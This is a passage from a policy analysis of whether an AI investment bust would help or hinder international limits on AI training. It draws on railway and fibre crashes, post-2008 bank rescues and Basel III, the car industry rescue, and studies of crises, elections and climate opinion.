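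Washington thus gained a right to inspect that would have been harder to get from a healthy company that didn't need a buyer. Officials reviewing the sale of a bankrupt neocloud could likewise insist on inspections. But Washington acted alone, to protect its own security and its ability to conduct surveillance. China probably wouldn't accept a similar agreement as proof that the United States was obeying a treaty unless Chinese inspectors could check the chips too.

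The review also took sixteen months. That delay did little harm to cables that would last for decades, but it would use up about a third of a chip's four-year working life. Lenders would press for a faster sale or for permission to sell the chips separately, and chips sold separately would be harder to track.

### How AI differs from railways and fibre

None of these crashes led to an international limit on building railways or cables, and no important government seems to have wanted one. Parliament and Congress could regulate their own companies without first asking whether a rival country would do the same. States did sign international agreements about railways and telecoms, but mainly to make traffic across borders easier. The cases therefore provide almost no evidence about whether a bust makes international limits easier or harder to reach.

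The crashes also provide little evidence about B at the level that matters for AI. People worried about railway accidents, monopoly prices and fraud, but no serious political movement wanted to stop railways or the internet on the grounds that they threatened human survival. A government that believed AI might threaten human survival would have a much stronger reason to accept a limit than any government had then, so the failure to restrict railway building after 1847 is weak evidence about what it would do.

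There is also no good comparison with countries that had no crash. Belgium planned and built its main railway lines from 1834, and much of continental Europe also relied on central planning. Governments there controlled the layout of the network from the start, which suggests that strong public control does not require a crash. But these cases don't show whether a crash makes such control more likely in a country that began without it.

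One finding that probably does apply to AI is that investors can lose a great deal while a technology remains valuable to everyone else. Harford cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovating American companies kept only 3.7% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, while the rest went mostly to consumers. If the benefits of AI were divided the same way, a bust that halved the companies' share would remove less than 2% of the total. C would then fall much less than the companies' expected profits. But governments may pay more attention to famous companies than to benefits spread across millions of customers, so the C they act on could still fall considerably.

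The clearest physical difference between AI chips and railways or fibre is durability. Railway embankments last for more than a century and fibre for decades, whereas AI chips wear out or become obsolete within several years. If 3% of a fibre network is in use and demand doubles every year, the network fills up in about five years. Most chips left idle for that long would no longer be useful. But an AI glut would probably be much less extreme. If half of all chips were idle, demand would only have to double once to use them all.

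The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites an argument by Mihir Kshirsagar, a technology policy specialist at Princeton, that "three-year-old chips at firesale prices" would not let newcomers challenge the technology giants, which can afford the latest hardware. On this argument, a repeat of the 2000s, when newcomers built large businesses on other companies' fibre, is less likely. But a developer could still use old chips to break a strict training cap, even if it had no chance of catching up with the leaders.

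The buildings and power connections will outlast the chips, and they are the parts of the AI boom that most resemble railway track. The Bulletin notes that owners could use some AI data centres for less demanding work, and that new long-distance power lines would be useful whatever happens to AI. After a bust, a company could fill an empty building with new chips as soon as investors returned, without waiting years for a grid connection. A limit that covered only new buildings would do little to prevent this, so governments would also need to limit the chips that go into existing ones.

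Harford reported another reason for Odlyzko's scepticism about the comparison. People in the 1840s at least understood how railways worked and what they were for, Odlyzko said, whereas with generative AI "we are losing contact with reality". He said this in November 2025. AI has since gained many more paying customers, but there is still much more uncertainty about what it will be able to do than there was about railways. People in 1850 did not conclude from the price of railway shares that trains did not work, but the greater uncertainty about AI means that a fall in investment could change officials' beliefs about the technology more.

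Quinn took some comfort from the 1840s, when the railway crash did limited damage because banks had stayed out of the boom, and hoped the same might be true of AI. Large American banks' exposure to the AI boom makes that less certain. If those banks suffered heavy losses, governments would face far more pressure to rescue them than Parliament faced to rescue railway shareholders.

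## Bank rescues after 2008 and the international rules that followed

Unlike the railway and fibre crashes, the banking crisis of 2008 led to an international limit. Within two years of the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsing, governments had rescued many of the world's largest banks and agreed on how much shareholders' money banks must have at risk. The United States, China and Russia were all on the committee that negotiated the rule.

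### From rescue to international rule

Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, and banks almost stopped lending to each other. The US Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to buy bad loans. Voters were furious, and the House of Representatives rejected the plan on 29 September. American shares then had their worst day since 1987. The House passed a revised bill on 3 October, and President Bush signed it the same day.

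The Treasury soon dropped its plan to use the money to buy loans and bought shares in banks instead, eventually putting $204.9 billion into 707 institutions (Duchin and Sosyura, *The Politics of Government Investment*, 2011). The shares paid the government 5% a year for the first five years and 9% after that, which encouraged banks to buy them back early.

International talks started the next month. The G20, a group of large economies whose meetings had previously brought together only finance ministers and central bankers, held its first leaders' summit in Washington in November 2008. At a second summit, in London in April 2009, the leaders created the Financial Stability Board to coordinate financial regulation. In Pittsburgh that September, they set a deadline of the end of 2010 for writing stricter rules on bank capital. The Basel Committee, where supervisors from the main economies negotiate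 common standards, had to write them.

In July 2010, while the committee was still working, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act. It created a consumer regulator, required annual tests of whether large banks could survive a severe recession, and banned banks from most speculative trading with their own money. On 12 September, the central bankers and supervisors who oversee the Basel Committee announced the main numbers in Basel III, the new international agreement.

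### What a capital requirement limits

A bank funds its loans partly with borrowed money, such as deposits, and partly with its shareholders' money, called capital. Suppose a bank has lent $100, of which $98 is borrowed and $2 is capital. If its customers fail to repay $3, the bank can't repay everyone it borrowed from. With $7 of capital, it could still repay them all, and only its shareholders would lose money.

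A capital requirement sets a minimum for the shareholders' part of a bank's funding, as a percentage of the bank's risk-adjusted assets. A safe government bond may count for nothing in that total, and a risky business loan for its full value. The strictest kind of capital is common equity, which is mostly money from ordinary shareholders and profits the bank has kept.

According to BIS's *Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision announces higher global minimum capital* (2010), Basel III raised the minimum for common equity from 2% to 4.5%. Banks also had to hold a further 2.5% as a buffer, for a total of 7%. A bank may draw on the buffer in a crisis, but the more it uses, the less it can pay out in dividends and bonuses. The agreement also narrowed what banks could count as common equity, which made the real increase larger still.

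The rule limits banks' growth. Leaving aside other kinds of capital, $7 billion of common equity could support $350 billion of fully weighted loans under a 2% requirement, but only $100 billion under a 7% requirement. Banks dislike this because shareholders' money costs them more than deposits. However, the rule also solved a problem for them. During the crisis, some banks kept paying high dividends and bonuses as their losses grew, which BIS calls a collective action problem. A bank that cut its dividend alone would have looked weaker than its rivals.

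### A slow start and a partial retreat

Governments gave banks more than eight years to comply fully. They worried that a bank forced to raise its ratio quickly would do so by lending less, which would have deepened the recession.

| From 1 January | Minimum common equity | Buffer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 3.5% | – | 3.5% |
| 2014 | 4.0% | – | 4.0% |
| 2015 | 4.5% | – | 4.5% |
| 2016 | 4.5% | 0.625% | 5.125% |
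| 2017 | 4.5% | 1.25% | 5.75% |
| 2018 | 4.5% | 1.875% | 6.375% |
| 2019 | 4.5% | 2.5% | 7.0% |

Basel III isn't a treaty, and the Basel Committee can't force any country to apply it. WilmerHale's *Basel III Capital Standards Are Announced* (2010) predicted that each G20 country would adopt the rules, or variations of them, over months or, more likely, years. American regulators adopted the main requirements in 2013. The European Union kept its version even after the committee's reviewers judged it "materially non-compliant" in 2014.

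The slow timetable also gave banks time to fight the rules. Dodd-Frank left regulators to write about 400 detailed rules, and three years later they had finished around two-fifths of them. In December 2014 Congress repealed most of a section that would have made banks move some risky derivatives trading into separate companies. Citigroup had received $45 billion in the rescue, and the New York Times reported in 2013 that the bank's lobbyists had drafted most of an earlier version of the repeal.

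In 2018 Congress exempted many banks with less than $250 billion of assets from the strictest supervision, including Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023. That July, regulators proposed to apply the last part of Basel III, which the Basel Committee had agreed in 2017, to all banks with more than $100 billion of assets. The proposal would have raised required capital by 9% according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), or 16% according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

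Large banks lobbied hard against the proposal, according to the Chinese newspaper 证券时报's *美联储重大宣布，华尔街迎“利好”* (2026), and the regulators never finished it. A detailed proposal only four months after a banking crisis was not enough to get a stricter rule adopted. The 2023 failures did far less damage than those of 2008, and the government's quick rescue of depositors may have made the problem seem solved.

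In March 2026, regulators appointed by President Trump published a new version of the Basel rule, which Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) calls a second full attempt. The Congressional Research Service calculates that it would raise required capital at the largest banks by 1.6%. But the same regulators have proposed easier stress tests and a lower surcharge for the eight most important banks, and have loosened a separate limit on total borrowing. Together, these changes would reduce required capital at the largest banks by about 6%.

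Several of them are already in force. The looser borrowing limit took effect in April, and in September the Federal Reserve voted 6–1 to average stress-test results over two years (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The final vote on the Basel rule is due on 10 December, according to *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed 2026). The banking industry was still asking for concessions in July. The derivatives association ISDA called the new proposal constructive but wanted lower capital requirements for some trading activities (ISDA 2026, *US Basel III Endgame Trading and Capital Markets Impact 2026 Update*).

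American delay has affected other countries. In January 2025 the Bank of England postponed its version of the rule until 2027, partly to see what the United States would do. In terms of the acceptance test, q had fallen, because Britain was less confident that the United States would bear the cost of the rule and so was less willing to bear it itself.

Even so, most of the limit has survived. The eight most important American banks need "Tier 1" capital, a slightly broader category than common equity, of at least 6%, plus the 2.5% buffer and a surcharge averaging 2.7%, for an average total of 11.2%. A 6% cut would lower that to the equivalent of about 10.5%, compared with 4% before Basel III. Unlike oil producers' 2020 quotas, which were meant to end as demand recovered, bank capital rules have lasted through a long recovery and three changes of president. A limit adopted in a slump can outlive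 the slump, although its opponents may spend years weakening it.

### The government's stake in recovery

A government that buys shares in a company gains when the company's profits recover, so it has a reason to avoid rules that would reduce those profits. In 2008 the Treasury also received options on banks' ordinary shares, which gained value as share prices rose. Basel III allowed government rescue funds already invested in banks to count as capital until 2018, even if they didn't meet the new definition.

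Political connections also affected who was rescued. Duchin and Sosyura examined 529 American financial companies that could apply for the money, excluding the very large firms that received it first. Of the 424 that applied, regulators approved 337. After accounting for size and financial health, a company was 9.1 percentage points more likely to be approved if it had a director who had worked at the Treasury or a banking regulator, and 6.3 points more likely if its headquarters were in the district of a member of an important finance subcommittee. Companies that spent more on lobbying and campaign contributions were also more likely to be approved.

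Duchin and Sosyura tested whether connected companies were simply better or more important in ways the data missed. They looked at connections that should not have mattered, such as donations to candidates who lost and lobbying of agencies that had no role in the rescue, and found that these had little effect. Shares of the most connected 25% of companies also did worse afterwards, returning 1.4 percentage points less every three months, relative to the market, than shares of the least connected 25%. If officials had used their connections to find the soundest companies, the most connected ones should have done better.

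In one case, Barney Frank, who chaired the House committee on financial services, added a provision to the rescue law to help OneUnited, a small bank in Boston. The bank received $12 million in December 2008, although regulators had ordered it to stop poor lending practices and abuses of executive pay. It then missed every dividend payment it owed the Treasury in 2009 and 2010.

An AI rescue could favour companies with former officials on their boards in the same way. But the study measures who received money, not whether the government then protected those companies from regulation, which matters most for international limits. The record after 2008 is more encouraging on that question. The British government still owned most of Royal Bank of Scotland in 2013, when Parliament made large banks separate their everyday banking from their investment banking. In the United States, ten large banks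 had repaid $68 billion by June 2009, a year before Dodd-Frank, so the government had little stake left in most of the companies it was about to regulate.

The rescue also gave governments a strong argument for the new rules. Voters had seen bankers keep the profits in good years while taxpayers covered the losses in bad ones, and higher capital requirements would make shareholders cover more of the losses next time. The ratchet that Ludwig and colleagues describe in fishing did not develop in banking, at least in the first few years.

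### Which companies can refuse a rescue

Governments differed in how much they could demand from banks. In *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts in the United Kingdom and the United States* (2014), the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke ask why the American rescue made taxpayers a profit while the British one lost them money. Both governments wanted all their large banks, even the healthy ones, to take part so that accepting money would not mark a bank as weak.

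In October 2008 the US Treasury secretary summoned the heads of nine banks and told them to accept government capital. Healthy banks such as Wells Fargo objected but gave in, because they earned most of their money in the United States and would have to deal with American regulators for years. HSBC, which earned most of its money outside Britain, refused government capital. The British government invested only in the weaker banks and lost money on them. Culpepper and Reinke conclude that American banks were more vulnerable to their government than people usually assume.

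Woll (2016) compared rescue schemes in several countries and argues that lobbying doesn't explain the differences between them, and that banks had the most power when they didn't act together. Ireland's government guaranteed its banks' debts in September 2008 and eventually put about €64 billion into them. Denmark's banks already had a joint association for dealing with failures, and through it they agreed to contribute up to 35 billion kroner to their rescue. A government can bargain with an organised industry over who pays, but it may have to pay for everything itself if nobody can speak for the industry.

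An AI rescue might look more like the British case. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave would probably need help first and would have to accept any conditions attached. Microsoft and Alphabet earn roughly half their revenue abroad and have profitable businesses outside AI, so they might refuse the money and its conditions. The government would then have the most control over companies that rent out chips and the least over some of those that train leading models. It could still pressure the hyperscalers, which need its permission to export advanced chips and want its contracts.

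### The carmakers and fuel economy

The rescue of the American car industry is the best-known case of a government apparently using a rescue to get an industry to accept a limit. President Bush lent General Motors and Chrysler $17.4 billion in December 2008, and President Barack Obama's administration later gave them much more. On 19 May 2009 Obama announced that new cars and light trucks would have to average 35.5 miles per gallon by 2016, while existing law required 35 by 2020. Carmakers had fought such increases for decades, but the heads of ten companies supported this one.

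Chrysler had filed for bankruptcy 19 days earlier and General Motors would do so 13 days later, so neither could easily have refused. But most of the ten companies, including Toyota, Honda, BMW and Ford, were not part of the rescue, although Ford received a government loan of $5.9 billion a month after the agreement to refit its factories to build more efficient cars. If the rescue had been the main reason for the agreement, we would expect these companies to have refused.

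Carmakers had other reasons to agree. In 2007 the Supreme Court had ruled that greenhouse gases were pollutants under the Clean Air Act, so federal regulators could restrict them. California had written its own emissions limits for cars, more than a dozen other states planned to copy them, and Obama had ordered officials to reconsider Bush's decision to block them. Carmakers could have faced different rules in different states. The May agreement gave them a single national standard, and in return they dropped their lawsuits against California.

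The rescue may still have helped by dividing the opposition. General Motors and Chrysler had been among the companies suing to stop the state limits, and without them the others would have had a weaker case in Congress. The rescue also affected Chrysler directly. The government let Fiat, which took over management of Chrysler, increase its shareholding by 5% if Chrysler committed to building a 40-mile-per-gallon car in the United States, which it did in 2012.

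The government's influence over the companies did not last. The government sold its last shares in Chrysler in 2011 and in General Motors in 2013. In 2019 both companies backed the Trump administration in its legal fight to stop California from setting its own standards. Ford and Honda, which had not been rescued, had instead reached a voluntary agreement with California. General Motors changed sides after Trump lost the 2020 election.

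If AI companies behaved as the carmakers did, a rescue would do most to win their support for an international limit when they already faced something they liked less. Several American states have restricted data centres, and AI companies might accept one national rule to escape many local ones. The government would still have to persuade China, whereas the fuel standard needed no other country's consent. Anyone proposing to attach conditions to an AI rescue would also have to decide what happens to those conditions once the companies repay the money.

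In the invented example, the government refused a limit after a rescue raised L to 35, because 60 was less than 65. If the government instead gave money only to companies that accepted the limit, L might rise to just 25. The right side would then be 55, which is less than 60, so the government would accept the limit. It would have to reach an international agreement before the companies repaid the money, and the large American banks repaid theirs in about eight months.

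### Helleiner and Drezner on how much changed

Scholars disagree about whether the international response to 2008 succeeded. In *The Status Quo Crisis* (2014), the political economist Eric Helleiner argues that the crisis changed surprisingly little in global finance, although many people had expected it to end the dollar's dominance or bring much tighter control of markets. Investors bought dollars for safety, and the Federal Reserve did more than the G20 to contain the crisis by lending dollars to foreign central banks. The Financial Stability Board could not make countries follow its standards, and most of the new rules corrected the existing system without replacing it.

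Daniel Drezner, an American political scientist, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *The System Worked* (2014). He points out that world trade and output recovered much faster than they had after 1929, and that governments mostly avoided the tariff wars of the 1930s. International bodies helped by agreeing on emergency spending and keeping markets open. He also credits them with Basel III, which took about two years, while Basel II had taken more than five.

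Drezner and Helleiner disagree partly because Drezner asks whether international bodies prevented a disaster, while Helleiner asks whether they changed how finance worked. Both can be right, since preventing a depression largely meant restoring the earlier system. On bank capital, they disagree mainly about whether a much higher minimum, phased in slowly, counts as a big change.

Helleiner's question is more relevant to international limits on AI. Governments have never had a cap on AI training, so adopting one would not restore anything. It would be closer to the kind of reform Helleiner thinks the crisis failed to produce. Drezner's evidence is still useful because it shows that the United States, China and Europe could agree quickly on a technical rule while their economies were in serious trouble.

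Both also give the United States a central role. In 2008 it issued the currency everyone needed and could shape the response largely as it wanted. A limit on AI would depend much more on China, which could refuse without losing access to anything comparable to emergency dollars.

### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Governments agreed on Basel III quickly partly because most of the work predated the crisis. The Basel Committee was set up in 1974, and its members agreed on minimum capital in 1988 and revised the rules in 2004. Supervisors in each country already inspected banks' accounts, so nobody had to invent a way to check compliance. In 2010 governments had to agree on higher minimums and tighter definitions for a limit they already accepted. By contrast, the United States and China agreed to set up their dialogue on AI only in September.

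The first Basel agreement is a better guide to how long an AI agreement might take. It followed a crisis that began in 1982, when Mexico and other developing countries could no longer repay their loans to foreign banks. Congress had to approve more money for the International Monetary Fund, and many voters saw this as a rescue of the banks. In 1983 it ordered American regulators to set minimum capital requirements for banks. American banks complained that their Japanese competitors could lend with less capital. The United States and Britain agreed on a common standard in January 1987, and Japan and others were pushed to join them by the prospect that their banks would have to meet it in London and New York. The Basel Committee reached its agreement in July 1988, six years after the crisis began, and banks had until the end of 1992 to comply.

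In *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998), the political scientists Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argue that Congress wanted an international rule largely to shift some of the cost of its domestic one onto foreign banks. If they are right, a domestic limit can lead the companies it restricts to support an international one. An American cap on training, perhaps imposed as a condition of a rescue, could likewise give AI companies a reason to want China to accept the same cap. But Japan had a reason to accept the banking rule, because its banks badly wanted to enter the London and New York markets. The United States already restricts Chinese companies' access to its best chips, so to win China's agreement it would have to offer to relax those controls or find some other inducement.

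The crises of 1982 and 2008 also provided direct evidence for the rule that followed. Banks with too little capital failed or needed rescuing, and officials could see that more capital would have helped. In the acceptance test, B rose sharply. In the invented example, the government refused before the bust because 60 was less than 80. If a crisis raised B from 100 to 140, the left side would rise to 84, which exceeds 80, and the government would accept even though C and L had not fallen.

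An AI bust would not raise B in this way. It would show that investors had paid too much for data centres, which is no evidence that superintelligence would be dangerous. Any increase in B would need another cause, such as an accident or a worrying new model, and would coincide with the bust only by chance.

Capital rules also protect the countries that adopt them, even if others cheat. A Swiss bank with more capital is less likely to need rescuing by Swiss taxpayers, whatever American banks do, and Switzerland set higher requirements than Basel III for its two largest banks. A low q therefore did less harm to Basel III than it would do to an AI agreement, because a country that stops AI development alone avoids much less of the danger if the danger is that anyone builds superintelligence.

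An AI bust that damaged banks could, however, naturally lead to a rule about lending to AI companies. The Basel Committee could tell banks to count loans to neoclouds at twice their value when calculating how much capital they need. With a 7% common equity requirement, a $100 million loan would then require $14 million of equity instead of $7 million. Banks would charge more for such loans, and some data centres would not be built. The committee already includes the United States and China, and its members could justify the change on financial grounds without agreeing about superintelligence.

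It would be a weak limit on AI. It would not affect training on existing chips, and hyperscalers could still build with their own profits. Pension funds and insurers don't have to follow the Basel Committee's rules, so some of the borrowing would move to them.

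## Statistical studies of crises, reform and public concern

Basel III followed an unusually large crisis, so it may be an exception. Economists have looked for patterns across dozens of crises in many countries. Other researchers have studied whether recessions make people worry less about climate change. Concern about climate change is probably the best available comparison for concern about superintelligence.

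### The theory that crises produce reform

In *The Benefit of Crises for Economic Reforms* (1993), the economists Allan Drazen and Vittorio Grilli argued that a crisis can leave a country better off. They built on a model in which every group knows that a policy, such as a large budget deficit, cannot last, but hopes that another group will bear the cost of ending it.

Suppose two groups are holding up a reform, and whichever gives in first will pay $10 billion more than the other. Waiting a year costs each group $1 billion, and each sees a 20% chance that the other will give in during that year. The expected gain from waiting is therefore $2 billion, so both wait. If high inflation then raises the cost of waiting to $3 billion, giving in becomes the better choice and the reform passes.

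In the Drazen and Grilli model, anything that makes inflation easier to bear, such as linking wages to prices, delays reform. A rescue after an AI bust could similarly delay reform.

But the theory assumes that reform ends the crisis. Balancing the budget stops inflation, for example, so each month of delay prolongs the harm. A cap on AI training would not end an AI bust and might deepen it, so delaying it would not leave governments worse off. A training cap also has obvious losers. Drazen has distinguished reforms of that kind, such as breaking up a monopoly, from those that benefit nearly everyone, such as ending inflation.

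### Tests across many countries

Abiad and Mody (2005), in *Financial Reform*, tested the theory on 35 rich and developing economies between 1973 and 1996. They scored how freely each country's financial system could operate and examined which events came before a change in the score. Countries tended to liberalise after a balance-of-payments crisis, when they ran short of foreign currency, but banking crises set liberalisation back.

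This is probably because a country short of foreign currency often has to borrow from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which may demand that it open its markets, while a government with failing banks often takes them over or restricts them. An American AI bust would be more like a banking crisis, since the United States borrows in its own currency and no foreign lender could dictate its policies.

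"Reform" in this research usually means less government control, while a limit on AI means more, so the result for banking crises is more encouraging for supporters of limits than it sounds. Abiad and Mody also found that a country's first reforms made further ones more likely. If AI limits worked the same way, a modest early agreement could matter more than a crisis. But nearly every country was liberalising in this period, so the study is a better guide to what sped up a popular policy than to what made an unpopular one possible.

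In *Crises, What Crises?*, Campos, Hsiao and Nugent (2010) studied about 100 countries between 1960 and 2000 and found that political crises mattered more than economic ones in whether governments opened up trade and loosened labour laws. In an earlier version, they reported that the effects varied by region and by how they measured a crisis, so the ranking may not hold everywhere.

Two of the three researchers, Campos and Nugent, returned to the subject after the banking crisis. In *Do economic crises lead to policy reform?* (2011), they argued that governments had so far failed to use the crisis for reform. Regulators had announced Basel III ten months earlier, but it tightened rules, and their research had measured liberalisation. Fidrmuc and Mayes, in *Crises, Reforms and Ideology*, also found little evidence that crises generally lead to reform.

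If political crises matter more, an AI bust would make limits easier to reach mainly by removing politicians who had opposed them. That fits Kingdon's account, in which a change of personnel can create an opportunity for policy change, but the new politicians might also oppose limits. Abiad and Mody found that new governments were as capable of reversing reforms as of extending them.

### Elections after banking crises

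Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015), in *Going to Extremes*, used the results of 827 national elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014 to compare the five years after a major banking crisis with other periods. Far-right parties gained the most. After allowing for economic growth and inflation, their vote share rose by about 30%, which would take a party from 6% to nearly 8%. Far-left parties made no similar gain.

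Governing also became harder. In crises since the Second World War, the governing parties' share of the vote fell by 4.4 percentage points, from an average of about 50%, and parliaments gained about one party. Earlier crises had no clear effect on either.

The next table compares three kinds of recession since 1950. It gives the approximate change four years after each began.

| | With a banking crisis | Ordinary recession | Severe, but no banking crisis |
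|---|---|---|---|
| Far-right vote | +28% | +7% | +5% |
| Governing parties' vote | −4% | 0% | +3% |
| Street protests, compared with trend | +29% | 0% | +4% |

Funke and colleagues suggest that voters excuse a recession caused by a war or an oil shock but blame politicians for a banking crisis and resent the bailouts. The contrast is less certain than the table makes it look. By the fifth year, the estimated rise in the far-right vote after severe recessions, though very imprecise, was nearly as large as after banking crises. The results also depend on how the researchers classified parties, such as their decision to count Italy's Five Star Movement as far left.

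Most of these effects begin to fade after about five years and are mostly gone after ten. Governments might therefore find it hardest to pass an agreement in the first few years after a bust, when AI companies would also be weakest and least able to resist one.

### How much governments then changed

*Resolving Debt Overhang* (Mian, Sufi and Trebbi, 2013) found an even larger loss of support in a sample of up to 70 countries between 1975 and 2010. The governing coalition's vote share fell by more than 6 percentage points, from an average of 56%, between the five years before a banking crisis and the five years after it. The paper counted whichever parties were governing at the time, so the fall was not just voters punishing the government in office during the crash.

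They also tested whether weaker governments carried out fewer reforms, using an IMF database that scores seven kinds of financial policy from 0 to 1. They looked at banking, currency, debt and inflation crises separately, which gave 28 combinations of crisis and policy. In 16 of them, policy changed by a statistically significant amount, but usually by less than 0.1. By comparison, adopting the first Basel agreement would raise a country's banking supervision score by about 0.33.

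On a combined scale from 0 to 21, the average change ranged from −0.13 after banking crises to +0.78 after currency crises. In the database, a change of 1 point counts as a reform and 3 points as a large one. After banking crises, governments tended to tighten credit controls, take ownership of more of the banking system and make it harder to open new banks, as Abiad and Mody's results would suggest.

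An average change close to zero can hide large reforms in opposite directions, such as one country loosening its rules by 3 points while another tightens them by 3. Mian and colleagues also counted big changes in either direction. Their estimates were too imprecise to show whether crises made big changes more or less common, and they describe their evidence of gridlock as "less clear-cut" than their evidence of weaker governments. In the years after a crisis, countries with weaker governments did tend to reform less.

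Mian and colleagues think a divided government is more likely to help groups that are already well organised, such as large banks, than scattered ones, such as people with mortgages. After an AI bust, this would favour AI companies over an angry but unorganised public, which supports Remmelt's view that campaigners would need to organise before a crash.

Governments have sometimes acted against a powerful group after a crash. In a separate dataset covering 1978 to 2002, countries weakened lenders' legal rights only twelve times, but several of those changes followed severe crises. Sweden and Finland did so after their banking crises of the early 1990s, and Indonesia and Thailand did so after the Asian crisis of 1997–98.

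### Regulation that follows the market

*Regulatory Cycles* (Dagher 2018), an IMF study of ten famous booms and busts, gives a stronger impression that crashes lead to regulation. The ten run from Britain's South Sea Bubble of 1720 to Spain's housing crash after 2007. In nearly all of them, governments loosened financial rules or supervision during the boom and tightened them after the bust. Incumbent politicians or parties lost power after all but one of the busts.

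The budget of the Securities and Exchange Commission, America's stock market regulator, followed this pattern. It stopped growing in real terms during the internet boom, although there was far more trading to watch, and rose sharply after the crash. In Spain, politicians had helped run the local savings banks that financed the housing boom. After the bust, the government barred elected officials from the savings banks' boards and moved the banking business into new commercial banks supervised by the central bank.

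Dagher also examined World Bank surveys of bank regulation from 2001 to 2011 and found that governments tended to tighten their rules more when a crisis had cost taxpayers more. On this evidence, an AI bust that required an expensive rescue would probably lead to stricter regulation than one that hurt only investors.

The study's main weakness is that Dagher chose some of the most spectacular crises in history. This may be why Dagher found large changes and Mian and colleagues found small ones on average. The ten cases do not include the British railway mania, after which Parliament abolished the Railway Commission. The first case is a doubtful fit, because Parliament passed the Bubble Act, which restricted the creation of new companies, in June 1720, before the crash. Regulation is also hard to measure, so Dagher relied mainly on historians' accounts.

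Dagher suggests changes in mood could explain the cycle. During a boom, voters and politicians think a financial disaster is unlikely, so costly rules seem unnecessary. After a crash, they think another disaster is likely and want protection. Almasi, Dagher and Prato (2022), in *Regulatory Cycles*, add elections to a formal model of this process. In their model, competent politicians take risks with regulation partly to impress voters, which makes the cycle worse.

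The same changes in mood could have the opposite effect on AI limits. Optimism about banks makes them seem safe, but people who expect AI to become extremely powerful often think it will be dangerous for that reason. A financial crash makes banks seem more dangerous, while an AI crash might make superintelligence seem less likely. In that case, regulation of lending to AI companies would tighten after a bust, as Dagher's cases suggest, while support for a training cap would decline.

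### Stricter rules at home and fewer treaties

A government can tighten regulation after a crash even when it is too weak to ratify an agreement. Regulators can often use powers they already have, and a new law may need only a modest majority. The US Senate passed Dodd-Frank in July 2010 by 60 votes to 39. A treaty with the same support would have failed, because it would have needed two-thirds of the senators voting, or 66 of the 99. Basel III did not need a two-thirds vote because it was not a treaty.

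Voters' anger may also favour domestic rules over international ones. Funke and colleagues note that far-right parties often blame foreigners or minorities for a crisis. A legislator who depended on those parties' voters could support punishing American AI companies and still oppose an agreement that required trusting China.

Unstable governments also make less reliable partners. Funke and colleagues found that countries were more likely to change leaders after post-war crises if their governing parties had a smaller share of the vote. In the invented example, suppose a bust in both countries has cut C to 30 and L to 20. If Beijing sees a one-in-three chance that the next American president will abandon the agreement, its q falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The left side is then 40 and the right side 50, so Beijing refuses.

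A president could instead sign an executive agreement without the Senate's approval, but a successor could usually withdraw from it easily. Congress could also write the limit into an ordinary law, which would be harder to undo. None of the election studies measured whether countries ratified fewer treaties after a crisis, so this part of the argument is an inference from weaker majorities.

### Whether recessions reduce concern about distant dangers

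Climate change is politically similar to superintelligence because most of the feared harm lies in the future, while the cost of preventing it begins now. In *Environmental Concern and the Business Cycle* (2010), the economists Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen found that when unemployment rose in an American state, people there searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". In national surveys, they also found that higher unemployment was associated with less belief that global warming was happening and less support for policies against it. Searches are an imperfect measure of concern because people also look up subjects that are in the news.

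Americans became more skeptical about global warming during the recession that followed the 2008 crisis. In Gallup polls in 2008, 60–65% agreed with statements that global warming was imminent, that it was not exaggerated and that scientists accepted it. By 2010 about 50% did, according to Energy Daily's *Climate Change Skepticism Stems from Recession* (2012).

Scruggs and Benegal (2012), in *Declining public concern about climate change*, found that concern fell in Europe between April 2008 and September 2009 by just as much as it did in the United States. Many observers blamed the American decline on party politics, but Republican politicians are unlikely to have had much influence in Europe. The European fall also came before November 2009, when hackers released climate scientists' emails and sceptics accused the scientists of misconduct.

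A later Yale study of 1,043 people disputed the economic explanation. According to a summary by NCEL, an organisation for American state legislators working on environmental issues, the study found no link between declining local economic conditions and people's beliefs about climate change or support for climate policies. The researchers thought changing signals from political leaders better explained the fall in concern.

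The two explanations are compatible. Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, combined 74 American surveys from 2002 to 2010 and found that political leaders and the economy both had large effects on public concern about climate change. A national recession could also worry people whose own towns were doing well, and a comparison between towns would miss that part of its effect.

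The most recent of these studies, *Do economic conditions affect climate change beliefs and support for climate action?* (Meyer 2022), supports the economic explanation, but mainly for people who were working or looking for work. It followed individual Americans in the years after the recession. When local unemployment rose by one percentage point, people in this group became 3–5 points less likely to believe that climate change was real and required action. A study that also included retired people and students could therefore have missed the effect.

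A rough calculation suggests this effect is large enough to matter. American unemployment rose by about 5 points during the recession, which would imply that belief fell by 15–25 points among people in the labour force. They made up about two-thirds of adults, so belief among all adults would have fallen by 10–17 points. One survey cited by NCEL recorded a drop from 71% to 57%, or 14 points. The match does not prove that unemployment caused the drop, because a local effect need not add up to a national one.

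A 14-point drop from 71% is a fall of about a fifth. In the invented example, a slightly smaller fall in B was enough to cancel the effect of a lower C and L. But B is the government's estimate of the harm, and officials may not change their estimates as much as voters do.

In *Economic Conditions and Public Opinion on Climate Change*, Benegal and Scruggs advise governments to introduce environmental policies in better economic times if they can, and to emphasise immediate economic benefits. Applied to AI, that advice contradicts Remmelt's hope of using a crash to limit AI, at least for limits that people support mainly because they fear a distant danger.

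### How closely an AI bust would resemble these cases

Recessions may affect opinion about AI differently from opinion about climate policy. A worker who fears unemployment may oppose climate policies that threaten jobs in coal or manufacturing, but could favour limits on AI to protect jobs from automation. If an AI bust caused unemployment, many people might blame AI for taking their jobs even where the real cause was the fall in investment. They would be more likely to want limits on how companies use AI than a cap on training, but campaigners could try to combine the two.

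An AI bust could also reduce concern by discrediting warnings about the technology, an effect the climate studies don't capture. A recession is not evidence about the climate, so those studies mainly measure whether people have more urgent worries or become less willing to pay. An AI bust could have those two effects as well.

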